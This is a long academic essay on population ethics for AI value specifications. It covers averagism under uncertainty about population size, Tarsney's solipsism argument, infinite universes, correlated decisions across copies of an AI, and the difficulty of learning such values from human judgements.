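The calculations about preventing extinction assumed that an averagist AI knew how many bystanders there were. A real AI could only assign probabilities to different numbers, and Tarsney and Thomas leave this uncertainty for future research. The uncertainty matters a great deal under expected averagism, the rule of maximising expected average welfare, because this rule gives small worlds far more weight than their probability alone would.

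### Why small worlds dominate

As we saw, averagism in effect divides an option's critical-level value by the number of lives in the world. This hardly matters if the background is large and the AI knows its size, because the divisor is then almost the same for every possible result. If the AI doesn't know the size, it divides by a different number in each possible world, and an option's expected gain is roughly

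p₁v₁/N₁ + p₂v₂/N₂ + …,

where p₁ is the probability of the first possible world, N₁ is the number of lives in it, and v₁ is the critical-level value that the option would add there. The AI therefore acts like a critical-level AI that has replaced each probability p with a weight proportional to p/N. Making every possible world a trillion times larger would not help, because the weights depend only on the ratios between the sizes. So the theorems carry over to expected value only if the AI is practically certain of a large background and knows roughly how large it is.

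Suppose an averagist AI is almost sure that the world contains 10²⁰ welfare subjects, but gives a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰ to a strange hypothesis on which only a thousand beings have ever been conscious. One extra unit of welfare raises the average by 10⁻³ in the small world and by 10⁻²⁰ in the large one. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 10⁻¹³ and about 10⁻²⁰, so the small world counts about ten million times as much in the AI's decision. The AI would therefore give one unit to one of the thousand rather than one unit to each of five million other beings.

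Many choices are unaffected by this distortion. If one option is better in every possible world, expected averagism favours it whatever the weights are. The distortion matters when the best option depends on which world is real, as it may when an AI considers the far future or which animals are sentient.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, analyses puzzles about an agent's place in the world by asking what the agent should do, given its values, instead of what it should believe. A related essay, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, applies this approach to an averagist who bets on human survival. Suppose humanity survives with probability p, and that the number of people who ever live is Ω if it survives and ω if it does not. Someone who mistook the averagist for a totalist would infer from these bets that it gave survival a probability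 of only

p′ = (p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω].

With p at one half, ω at 10¹¹ and Ω at 10¹⁷, p′ is about one in a million. The averagist still believes that survival has a probability of one half, and would bet according to ordinary probabilities on matters unrelated to survival. But if 10²⁰ bystanders exist whether or not humanity survives, p′ rises to 0.4998. A large background of known size therefore corrects for uncertainty about the size of the foreground, but nothing comparable corrects for uncertainty about the size of the background.

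### The solipsism argument

The smallest world a person could inhabit contains nobody else. Tarsney (2023), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, argues that even a tiny chance of living in such a world can make an averagist selfish. Tarsney credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing the problem first, in a 2017 blog post, *The average utilitarian's solipsism wager*.

Solipsism is the hypothesis that only I exist and that the external world is a figment of my imagination. To estimate its probability, Tarsney first claims that nobody should be more than 90 per cent confident that common sense is right about the basic nature of reality. At most nine-tenths of the remaining 10 per cent should go to possibilities that no one has thought of, which leaves at least 1 per cent for the known alternatives. Solipsism doesn't seem vastly less likely than the others, and there aren't thousands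 of equally plausible ones, so its probability should be at most a few orders of magnitude below 1 per cent. Tarsney considers anything between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻² reasonable. In a social media survey of 32 people, which Tarsney calls "extremely unscientific", the median answer among those who gave a single figure was 1 per cent.

Tarsney's example is an averagist named Ava, who gives solipsism the lowest of these probabilities, 10⁻⁹, and believes that if it is false, there are 10¹⁸ welfare subjects. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If other people exist, helping them raises the average by 10⁻¹², a million times as much as helping herself would. If they don't exist, helping herself raises the average by a full unit. The expected gain is about 10⁻⁹ from the selfish option and 10⁻¹² from the altruistic one, so Ava should be selfish,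 giving her own interests a billion times as much weight as anyone else's. The selfish option is better whenever she gives solipsism a probability above about 10⁻¹².

Averaging over fewer people reduces the effect. If Ava ignored past people, or averaged the welfare of those alive at each moment and added up the averages, solipsism would change the relevant population by a smaller factor.

A variable value view can also reduce the problem. Tarsney considers one with g(n) = n / (n + k) and k set at a billion, so even the solipsist's world counts as if it had a billion inhabitants. On this view, Ava would help the others. But if the real population were 10²², someone who gave solipsism the same probability would still give their own interests about 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's. Setting k far above the size of any world the agent considers possible would remove the problem, but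 it would also make the view almost indistinguishable from totalism.

Geometric rank weights make the problem much worse. Suppose each person's weight is 0.99999 times the weight of the next worse-off person, and an agent can either take one unit for itself or give one unit to each of a million others, none of them among the billion worst off. If solipsism is true, the agent is the worst-off person in the universe and gets almost full weight. If the probability of solipsism is 10⁻⁹, the selfish option has an expected value of about 10⁻⁹, and the altruistic one less than 10⁻⁴³³⁶. Weights that fall more slowly would avoid this, but Tarsney thinks they would probably make the view totalist in practice.

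Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total welfare largely avoid averagism's problem, because they do not divide by population size. For a given distribution of welfare among the bystanders, a new life adds practically the same value whether there are 10²⁰ of them or 10⁵⁰, so the AI can average over the possible distributions using their ordinary probabilities. Egalitarian views that subtract the penalty from average welfare still have the problem.

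One could dismiss solipsism by ignoring very small probabilities. Tarsney notes that this policy has serious drawbacks. It also would not help in less exotic cases, where the probability of a small population is too large to ignore. Suppose an averagist is 99 per cent confident that advanced civilisations will bring the number of welfare subjects to 10⁵⁰, and gives 1 per cent to a total of only 10²⁰. Even after adjusting for these probabilities, the same improvement in someone's life carries about 10²⁸ times as much weight in the smaller world.

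Uncertainty about which animals are sentient raises the same difficulty. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that only vertebrates are welfare subjects, which gives a population of 10²⁰, and that insects are too, which gives 10²⁶. A totalist AI would count a unit of welfare for an insect at half the value of a unit for a fish, because it is unsure whether insects have any welfare. An averagist AI would count it at about a millionth of the value of a unit for a fish.

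Tarsney leaves open whether we should reject these axiologies, give them special rules for decisions under risk, or accept that the best way to improve the world is to act selfishly. A designer is unlikely to choose selfishness for an AI, so the remaining options are to give it different values or a different rule for handling risk.

Pruss (2025), in *Combining epistemic utilities*, finds the same structure in a theory that says one should adopt whatever beliefs maximise the expected average accuracy of everyone's beliefs. One person's error lowers the average more if there are few people, so the theory favours believing that there are few. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced between 10 people and 1,000, and that a belief's inaccuracy is the square of the gap between one's credence and the truth. Minimising the expected effect on average inaccuracy then means minimising (1 − q)²/10 +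 q²/1,000, where q is one's credence that there are only 10 people. The best q is 100/101, or about 99 per cent, although the evidence supports 50 per cent. Pruss considers this result weird and suggests summing accuracy instead. Averagism about welfare does not give one this reason to distort one's beliefs.

### If the agent is an AI

The agents in Tarsney's argument are people who know that they have welfare. An AI may not have welfare, and any conclusion about an AI is an inference from that argument.

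An AI that is certain it has no welfare has no reason to favour itself. A world containing only the AI would have no average welfare to raise, so the AI can ignore that possibility. The smallest world that affects its choice then contains one other being, who might be the user giving it instructions. If the AI assigned a probability of 10⁻⁹ to this user being the only conscious being, it would favour the user over everyone else as strongly as Ava favours herself.

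An AI that was unsure whether it was sentient might still favour itself. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to being a welfare subject and, if it is one, 10⁻⁹ to being the only one. Its overall probability of being the only welfare subject is then 10⁻¹², which is about the point at which Ava would be indifferent between one unit for herself and a million units for others. If the AI were more confident that it was sentient, it would favour itself.

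This sensitivity also makes an averagist AI easier to manipulate with false evidence, because raising the probability it assigns to a tiny world from one in a trillion to one in a billion could be enough.

### The self-indication reply

Ava's calculation ignores what she might learn from her own existence. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, an online essay, replies that this evidence exactly cancels the bias towards small worlds. The essay relies on the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible people. You multiply the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

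For example, suppose God tossed a fair coin and created one inhabited planet if it landed heads or 99 equally populated ones if it landed tails. On the self-indication assumption, you should be 99 per cent confident that it landed tails. On the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the people who actually exist, and the probability of tails stays at one half.

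The self-indication assumption multiplies a world's probability by its population, and averagism divides the value of each benefit by the same number. Ava's probability for solipsism falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁷, so the chance that she is alone adds only 10⁻²⁷ to the expected value of helping herself. The altruistic option is still worth about 10⁻¹², and the selfish one only about 10⁻¹⁸. Whatever the size of the real population, Ava should give her own interests only one part in a billion more weight than other people's.

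The reply assumes that 10⁻⁹ was Ava's probability before she considered her own existence. Tarsney defends that figure by appealing to modesty about metaphysics, and he seems to mean it as the probability we should have given everything we know. To lower it to 10⁻²⁷, Ava would need extraordinary confidence in a disputed rule of reasoning. One reader of the essay objected that the probability of solipsism should have some lower limit that doesn't depend on how many people there might be.

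The assumption also has other odd consequences. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the two remaining theories of the universe, which are equally plausible. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. The same reasoning makes it almost certain that there are infinitely many people, if that is possible.

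As another reader pointed out, selfishness can be the better option for Ava even if she is nearly certain of the self-indication assumption. Suppose she gives it 99 per cent of her confidence and gives the other 1 per cent to a view on which her existence is no evidence about the size of the world. Her overall probability for solipsism is then about 10⁻¹¹, ten times the level at which selfishness becomes the better option.

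The cancellation also requires the observers to be the same beings whose welfare the AI averages. In the example about insects, suppose that only humans count as observers and that there are equally many of them whether or not insects are sentient. The self-indication assumption then leaves the probabilities unchanged, and insects still count for a millionth as much as fish. An AI would also have to ask whether observers like itself are more common in worlds with more welfare subjects. Armstrong's approach avoids assigning anthropic probabilities, so nothing cancels the division when an agent decides alone, and the averagist's preference for acting on small worlds is just part of its values.

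### Other rules for averaging under risk

An averagist could instead evaluate risky options by the rule mentioned earlier, expected total welfare divided by expected population. This rule comes from a 2016 thesis by Teruji Thomas. Tarsney and Thomas say averagists have good reasons to look beyond expected value, citing that thesis and a 2020 paper by David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Thomas. Ava's choice does not change the expected population, so under Thomas's rule she picks the option with more expected total welfare and helps the others.

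The drawback, as Tarsney shows, is that the rule can rank one option above another that gives a higher average however things turn out. This can happen, for example, when a fair coin determines the result of each option.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 95 ÷ 5 = 19 |
| Second | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 |

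The second option has the higher average on both heads and tails, but the rule favours the first because the first puts more people in the happier result. This example works only if nobody else exists. With even one bystander at welfare 0, the first option has the higher average on tails, at 18 against 10.5.

If the background's size is uncertain, the rule also gives large worlds a dominant influence over the critical level. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain only 10²⁰ small animals, with an average welfare of 0, or to contain those animals and 10⁵⁰ members of advanced civilisations, with an average welfare of 5. The AI can add one life, whose welfare would be the same in either case.

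| Rule | Adding the life is an improvement if its welfare is above |
|---|---|
| Expected average welfare | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Expected average welfare with the self-indication assumption, counting every being as an observer | 2.5 |
| Expected total welfare ÷ expected population | just under 5 |

Expected averagism makes the welfare of advanced civilisations almost irrelevant to this choice unless the AI is practically certain that they exist. Its bias towards small worlds therefore keeps it close to totalism here, and both remedies move it further away. Under the third rule, even a one-in-10²⁰ chance that the civilisations existed would put the critical level at almost 5, because their expected number would still be ten billion times the number of animals.

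*Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) discusses another alternative, which averages each possible person's expected welfare given that they exist. This gives full weight to someone with only a one-in-a-billion chance of existing. Like Thomas's rule, it can favour an option with a lower average in every case. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Under option A, Ann and Bob both have welfare 5 on heads, and only Bob exists, with welfare 1, on tails. Under option B, only Ann exists, with welfare 6, on heads, and both have welfare 2 on tails. B has the higher average either way, but A scores 4 and B scores 3 under the rule.

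### Worse for everyone the choice affects

Expected averagism never prefers an option whose average is lower in every case, which is its main advantage over these two rules. But Gustafsson and Spears show that it can prefer an option that is worse for everyone the choice affects. Their example again involves Ann and Bob and two equally likely states of the world.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected average |
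|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann at 1, Bob at 1 | Bob at 7, no Ann | 4 |
| B | Ann at 1, Bob at 9 | Bob at 1, no Ann | 3 |

Whichever option the AI picks, Ann exists at welfare 1 on heads and doesn't exist on tails, so the choice makes no difference to her. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under A and an even chance of 1 or 9 under B, so B is clearly better for him. Expected averagism still favours A, because Bob gets the 9 under B only when Ann exists, and dividing by two people halves its effect on the average. It would favour A even if B also raised Ann's welfare from 1 to 2.

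This objection does not depend on negative welfare, on solipsism or on any view about how the ancient Egyptians lived. An averagist could reply that the average itself matters, not what is better for particular people, but no one else's interests count against Bob's in this case.

A large background of known size removes the conflict. If at least three bystanders exist whether the coin lands heads or tails, expected averagism ranks B higher, whatever the bystanders' welfare. An uncertain background can bring the conflict back at any scale. Suppose an AI thinks the universe is equally likely to contain 10²⁰ or 10²¹ welfare subjects, and it can place one of two free bets for Bob. One gives him 6 units of welfare if the universe is the smaller size, and the other gives him 50 units if it is the larger. An averagist AI would choose the first bet, although the second gives Bob the same chance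 of gaining more than eight times as much and neither affects anyone else.

Gustafsson and Spears add that similar reasoning applies to some versions of variable value views, rank-discounted views and egalitarianism, and to maximising the expected welfare of the worst-off person, but not to additive views.

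## Infinite universes and correlated choices

Tarsney and Thomas's proofs concern worlds with a finite number of welfare subjects, most of whom an AI cannot affect. Both conditions may fail. The universe may contain infinitely many inhabited planets. If AIs elsewhere make decisions much as this one does, its choice is also evidence about what happens to people it could never reach.

### The average of an infinite population

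Suppose that infinitely many beings are at welfare 0 and infinitely many are at 10. If we count them alternately (0, 10, 0, 10), the running average settles at 5. If we count nine beings at 0 before each one at 10, the average settles at 1. Neither group ever runs out, so both counts eventually include everyone exactly once. Other orders can give any average from 0 to 10.

This matters to an averagist AI if it still uses the background's average as its critical level. Suppose it can either raise ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 or create a trillion people at 1.5. With a critical level of 1, creating the trillion is 50 times as good as helping the ten billion. With a critical level of 5, creating them is 350 times as bad as helping the ten billion is good. The two cases have the same beings at the same welfare levels and differ only in the order of counting.

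Some orderings of an infinite population have no average welfare. Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, describes a sequence of welfare levels that begins 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and continues with four 1s, four −1s, eight 1s and so on. The running average falls back to 0 at the end of each block but always rises above a third in the middle of the next one. An averagist could therefore never settle whether adding a life at welfare 0.2 improved this population. A totalist would count it as an improvement, because totalism's critical level is always 0. The problem is harder for egalitarian views, which depend on the proportion of lives at every welfare level, because those proportions also vary with the order.

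### Finite changes to an infinite world

Even if everyone agreed on an order, an AI that could affect only finitely many lives could not change the average. Adding a thousand units of welfare raises the average of the first N beings by 1,000/N, which approaches zero as N grows. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) calls the general problem "infinitarian paralysis". If the world already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, adding or removing a finite amount leaves both totals unchanged, so preventing a catastrophe seems no better than causing one. Bostrom noted that average welfare is "just as imperturbable by human agency" as total welfare.

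The convergence theorems do not remove this problem by themselves. With a finite background, an averagist AI's options still differ slightly in their averages, but with an infinite one the averages are equal. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, warns against reading limits too literally. If we repeatedly double the width of a one-metre square and halve its height, the area stays at one square metre. But if we could do this infinitely many times, we would be left with a line, which has no area.

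Tarsney and Thomas suggest a new rule for infinite worlds that differ in only finitely many lives. The AI should compare only those lives, using the additive view that its own view approaches as the background population grows. For averagism, this is the critical-level view with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas find it natural to think that non-additive views should agree exactly with their additive counterparts in an infinite world.

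The rule would remove several difficulties that arise when the background is finite. The existing background would be large enough for every pair of options. Variable value views that act like averagism only in populations above 10⁶⁰ would do so here, because an infinite population exceeds any finite threshold. Averagism would also stop ranking one option very slightly above another when the two have equal critical-level value.

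However, Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that the rule does not define the average or the distribution of an infinite background. Nor does it cover worlds that differ in infinitely many lives. It also doesn't settle how an AI should act when it is unsure whether the universe is infinite. An AI that maximised expected average welfare would act only on the finite possibilities, even if it were 99.9 per cent sure that the universe was infinite, because its choices could not change the average in an infinite universe. To give the infinite possibilities some influence, a designer would have to decide how much a gain in critical-level value in an infinite universe is worth compared with a gain in average welfare in a finite one.

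Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers another way to count finite changes in an infinite universe. It measures infinite sums with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. If ω is an infinite number of bystanders, then by the earlier formula foreground X changes the average by v(X) / (|X| + ω), where v(X) is X's critical-level value. This change is infinitely small but not zero. If v(X) is greater than v(Y), X also gives the higher average, because ω exceeds the threshold for every pair of finite foregrounds.

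That calculation averages over lives, but Ord averages welfare over space and gets a different result. An AI cannot change the volume of an infinite universe, so adding any life with positive welfare raises the average per unit of volume and counts as an improvement, as it does under totalism. Ord acknowledges that the method needs a privileged point from which to start measuring, and there is no physical reason to think the universe has one. In badly behaved cases, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreal numbers. For Pivato's sequence, that choice would determine whether a life at 0.2 was worth adding.

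### Ranking whole infinite worlds

Pivato proposes counting people in an order set by their positions in space and time. We pick a point, average the welfare of everyone within some distance of it, and let the distance grow without limit. If the number of people grows more slowly than exponentially with distance, the starting point makes no difference, because the people near the edge become a negligible share of those counted. Since observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and times, Pivato widens the range of observers as the region grows. Averaging a function of each person's welfare, such as its square root, gives a prioritarian version.

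Pivato argues that this average is the best way to evaluate an infinite population, partly because the trade-off between the number of people and their quality of life no longer makes sense there. Some standard objections to averagism are also weaker in this setting. An infinite version of the Sadistic Conclusion would compare the proportions of people at different levels of well-being. For example, a world with 99 per cent of people at 10 and 1 per cent at −10 has an average of 9.8, while a world with 1 per cent at 10 and 99 per cent at 1 has an average of about 1.1. Averagism ranks the first world higher despite its terrible lives, and Pivato does not find this kind of ranking obviously wrong. Four rival criteria from the economics of justice between generations leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

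Pivato's average ignores every finite change, which Tarsney and Thomas's rule can handle. One could combine them by first comparing the averages of two worlds and, if the worlds differ only finitely, using their shared average as the critical level. The combined rule would still give no answer when the running average does not converge.

Pivato's measure also depends on where people are. It stays the same if people move only short distances, but not if we rearrange them so thoroughly that one in ten nearby beings is at welfare 10 instead of one in two. No ranking can both ignore every rearrangement and satisfy the Pareto principle, which says that a world is better if it is better for some and worse for no one. Ord illustrates the conflict with a world whose successive periods have welfare 1, 2, 3 and so on. Delaying everything by one period and putting a neutral period first seems harmless,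 and it gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. But taking one unit from every period gives the same list and is clearly worse.

Theorists have responded by giving up different things. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, keeps the Pareto principle for people, which, together with some other plausible assumptions, implies that a great many infinite worlds are incomparable. Wilkinson uses Expansionism, which adds up the differences between two worlds over ever larger regions and so makes location matter. Discounting later welfare exponentially can keep totals finite, but Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that it greatly weakens the case for caring about the far future.

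Additive views avoid most of these problems when outcomes differ in only finitely many lives, because the differences then have the same sum in any order. The problems return if a choice makes a difference to infinitely many lives. *On infinite ethics* distinguishes two ways this could happen. A choice could causally affect infinitely many lives, which would require unusual physics, or it could be correlated with the choices of distant agents, which would require only that those agents resemble us.

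### Evidence about what others will do

Evidential decision theory recommends the option that gives the strongest evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the option likely to cause the best outcome.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between evidential and causal decision theory with two boxes of medicine. Box A contains one dose of a life-saving cure. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected you to take only B, and none otherwise. On the evidential calculation, taking only B gives an expected 9.9 doses and taking both gives 1.1. On the causal calculation, taking both always gives one dose more than taking only B, because your choice cannot change what is already in B.

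Copies of one AI model make correlated choices. If a thousand copies receive the same question and the same data, each copy's answer is strong evidence about the other answers, though it causes none of them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends this reasoning to similar agents in distant civilisations. Taking their values into account when we act makes it more likely that they do the same for us. An averagist AI that accepted this argument might give some weight to totalist values because similar AIs elsewhere held them. That would narrow the gap between the two value specifications without relying on the convergence theorems.

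### Why more regions bring no convergence

Correlation can also prevent convergence. The following calculation is not in Tarsney and Thomas's paper or in the work on correlated decisions, but it needs only the definition of an average. Suppose that the universe contains M similar regions, each with b bystanders at welfare c. An AI in each region can add x lives at welfare u, and all the AIs choose alike. The average changes by

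M(bc + xu) / M(b + x) − c = x(u − c) / (b + x).

M, the number of regions, cancels. Dividing the top and bottom by b gives a change of (u − c) × (x/b) / (1 + x/b), which depends on the ratio x/b but is the same for one region as for a trillion. If only one AI acts, the change is instead x(u − c) / (Mb + x). The bystanders in the other regions then dilute its effect, and averagism approaches a critical-level view as M grows.

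For example, suppose each of ten regions contains 100 bystanders at welfare 0, and an AI can add either one life at 100 or 200 lives at 1. If only this AI adds lives, there are 1,000 bystanders in total, and an averagist AI prefers the 200 lives, as totalism does and as we saw with Repugnant Addition. If the AIs in all ten regions choose alike, the average is 0.99 with the one life and 0.67 with the 200, so an averagist AI that follows evidential decision theory prefers the one life at 100. Adding more regions of this kind doesn't change that preference. When the AIs choose alike, averagism and totalism agree only if each region has at least 199 bystanders.

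Wilkinson, citing Tarsney and Thomas, suggests in a footnote that averagism and egalitarianism behave much like additive theories here because the world already contains so much value. The calculation shows that this follows if the correlated agents can change only a small share of the world, but not if they can change a large share. Suppose that every region contains ten billion people at welfare 1 and nobody else. The AI's choice determines what happens in some share of the regions, and people in the rest stay at 1. The table gives the average welfare across all regions.

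| Share of regions that follow the AI's choice | Raise ten billion people to 2 in each | Create a trillion people at 1.5 in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.010 | 1.250 |
| 25 per cent | 1.250 | 1.481 |
| 49 per cent | 1.490 | 1.490 |
| 75 per cent | 1.750 | 1.493 |
| 100 per cent | 2.000 | 1.495 |

An averagist AI creates the new people if its choice determines what happens in less than 49 per cent of the regions, and helps the existing people if the share is higher. A totalist AI creates the new people in every row of the table. The top rows represent weak correlation. If choosing an option makes each distant AI only 1 per cent more likely to choose it, an averagist AI still chooses much as it would under a critical-level view.

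An averagist AI that uses causal decision theory may not agree with totalism either, because the critical level depends on what it expects the other AIs to do. If it expects nearly all of them to raise their people to 2, the critical level is about 2, and each new life at 1.5 counts as a loss. If it expects them to create new people, the critical level is about 1.495, and creating a trillion more people adds only half as much as helping the existing ten billion. In both cases the causal averagist helps the existing people, as the evidential averagist does when all the AIs choose alike.

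Other views respond differently to many identical regions. An inequality penalty that depends only on proportions gives the same ranking for a trillion regions as for one. As the number of regions grows, variable value views approach averagism, and views with rank weights that level off above zero approach totalism. Views with geometric weights approach a form of leximin, as Asheim and Zuber's result about copying populations implies.

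The formula also holds for infinitely many regions if we measure the average as Pivato does. Correlated choices then change an infinite world's average by a finite amount, so an evidential averagist AI avoids paralysis. But Tarsney and Thomas's rule no longer applies, because the options differ in infinitely many lives. The nearest counterpart to totalism would compare welfare per unit of volume. It would favour creating the trillion in every region, while averagism would favour helping the existing people.

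### Gambles in many regions

Wilkinson mainly argues that evidential decision theory makes risk aversion irrelevant to moral choices. If infinitely many agents face the same choice between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38, and their gambles are independent, the gamble is certain to do more good overall, even though saving one person may seem better. Wilkinson assumes that value is additive.

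For averagism, a similar calculation leads to a rule from the discussion of uncertainty, which ranks options by expected total welfare divided by expected population. If a great many regions take independent gambles, the universe's average welfare will almost certainly be close to that ratio. In the earlier coin-toss example, the rule ranks the first option higher. If each region tosses its own coin, the first option does produce the higher universal average, about 19 compared with about 12 for the second. With a single toss, this ranking looked like a mistake because the second option had the higher average whether the coin landed heads or tails.

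Correlated choices affect the case for preventing extinction. Eighteen civilisations of 10⁵² people at average welfare 0 were enough to bring the averagist exchange rate within 3 per cent of the critical-level one, but civilisations cannot serve as a background in that way if their survival depends on choices correlated with ours. Suppose each has the same number of past vertebrates, the same present population and the same possible future of 10⁵² people as we assumed for our own. If they all choose alike, the averagist rate stays at about 4 × 10¹⁰ however many there are, compared with 2 × 10⁴² on totalism.

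### How much correlation to expect

Nobody knows how many distant agents resemble us or how closely. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even weak correlation can matter if there are enough of these agents. In the two-box case, the evidential stakes are 8.8 times the causal ones before we count anyone else. They argue that someone with only 1 per cent confidence in evidential decision theory should still follow it if more than about 1,025 other agents face similar choices and each is 1 per cent more likely to take one box if that person does. The argument assumes that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should weigh the stakes under each.

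Their argument carries over to averagism when causal and evidential decision theory disagree. A single region's effect on the average is inversely proportional to M, while the combined effect of all the regions does not shrink, so the evidential stakes again grow relative to the causal ones. A strictly averagist AI that is undecided between the two theories would therefore lean towards evidential reasoning in a huge universe.

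Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. If they were as numerous as the agents who choose as we do, the effects could cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that we have no reason to think we are so unusual that most agents similar to us do the opposite. Wilkinson gives much the same reply. The inference is reasonable, but it is based only on agents from one planet.

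Designers can directly test how correlated the choices of one model's copies are. Suppose that a thousand copies each set a health policy for a million people. Past humans are 100,000 times as numerous as the people one copy affects, but only 100 times as numerous as the people all the copies affect. When the copies are counted together, averagism therefore matches the critical-level view's ratios to within about one part in 100, rather than one part in 100,000. A designer who chooses the model's values causally influences every copy, so the relevant foreground for that decision is everyone the copies affect, whichever decision theory is correct.

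## Learning and choosing an AI's values

The convergence results pose a problem for value learning, in which an AI infers its value specification from people's choices and judgements. If two specifications lead to the same choices because the background population is large, nobody can tell from examples of those choices which one the AI has learned.

### What small choices leave open

Suppose human supervisors compare pairs of options, each affecting a population X of at most a thousand lives, and there is a population Z of 10¹³ bystanders with average welfare c. By the earlier derivation, averagism ranks options by their critical-level value multiplied by |Z| / (|X| + |Z|), which here differs from 1 by at most one part in ten billion. If the noise in the supervisors' judgements is about as large as the differences in value between options, it would take something like 10²⁰ comparisons to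 distinguish averagism from the critical-level view.

Averagism and the critical-level view lead to different choices if the AI revises its estimate of c. Suppose that everyone involved in training took the background's average to be 0, and that the AI later learns that it is 1.6. If two AIs had identical training records but one learned averagism and the other the critical-level view, the averagist AI would switch, as we saw, from creating a trillion people at 1.5 to helping the ten billion who exist, while the other would still create the trillion.

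Averagism and the critical-level view can also disagree if the AI acts on a much larger scale than its supervisors did. Suppose there are again 10¹³ bystanders at welfare 0, and the AI can create either 10¹³ people at 100 or 10¹⁵ people at 1.5. The critical-level view favours the larger group because it has 50% more total welfare. Averagism favours the smaller group because the average over everyone, including bystanders, would be 50 rather than about 1.49.

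Machine-learning researchers study a general form of this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour also produce the same data, so no method that relies on those data alone can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that two things remain undetermined if the expert always faces the same environment. The rewards can differ in situations that the expert never reaches, and reward can be moved between earlier and later steps in ways that don't change the expert's behaviour. The theorem concerns a formal model of sequential decisions, so applying it to population ethics is an inference, but no supervisor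 has faced a choice about 10¹⁵ lives.

Many realistic data sets would reveal even less. If hospital software only shifts care among existing patients, every option contains the same number of lives, so averagism, totalism and every critical-level view predict the same choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with similar gaps in models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of AI responses. In the standard model, adding a constant to every response's score changes no prediction. If the model also learns a spread around each score, neither does multiplying all the scores and spreads by the same number. The paper proves that the rates at which responses pass two fixed thresholds determine both the scores and the spreads. To find a critical level, a designer would similarly need judgements about whether adding a life at a given welfare level is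 an improvement.

How much such a gap matters depends on what the AI will do. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of rewards that fit the feedback equally well the feasible set. They note that most algorithms pick one member arbitrarily and treat it as correct. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set, and use that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for a particular use.

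Suppose that hospital data are compatible with any critical level from 0 to 3. This uncertainty does no harm when the AI allocates care. But if the AI must decide whether to create a trillion people at welfare 1.5, declining loses 1.5 units per life if the true level is 0, and creating them loses 1.5 units per life if it is 3. The AI cannot learn the true level by adopting a cautious decision rule.

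*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that even infinite data do not in general reveal a player's complete rewards, and mentions observing the player in different environments as a remedy. For population ethics, supervisors could judge the same choice against different stated backgrounds. For example, they could say whether adding a life at welfare 5 is good when a trillion bystanders are at 0, and again when the trillion are at 10. Supervisors with additive values would give the same answer both times, while averagists would approve only in the first case.

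A test for egalitarianism would keep the bystanders' average welfare fixed and vary its spread. With the earlier inequality penalty and α = ¼, adding a life at 1.5 is an improvement if half the bystanders are at 0 and half at 10, but not if all of them are at 5. These tests would work only if people could make sense of a trillion bystanders, which is doubtful.

### How people judge populations

Psychologists have only recently begun to study what people think about population ethics. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Three were about how people weigh happiness against suffering, two were about adding new people, and four were about whether people care about total or average welfare.

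Participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. They considered it good to add a happy person to the world and bad to add an unhappy one, and on average they judged adding a person with a neutral life to be a slight improvement. When comparing populations, they favoured both higher totals and higher averages. They cared enough about the average to prefer adding suffering people to a miserable world when this raised it. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, the preference for higher totals became stronger. A value learner trained on quick answers might therefore end up closer to averagism than one trained on considered answers.

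Caviola and colleagues describe their subject as evaluating whole worlds. In their opening example, a world has 2.5 billion people, 1.5 billion of them unhappy. Forty years later it has 5 billion people, 2 billion of them unhappy, and they ask the reader whether it has improved. The example does not mention past generations, animals or life elsewhere.

This omission matters for the finding about miserable worlds. In the earlier example based on Parfit's Hell Three, adding a thousand people at −90 to a thousand at −100 raises the average if nobody else has ever lived. But if there are also 112 or more bystanders at welfare 0, adding the same thousand people lowers the average. Someone who averaged over the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would reject the addition unless those humans' lives had been almost as miserable.

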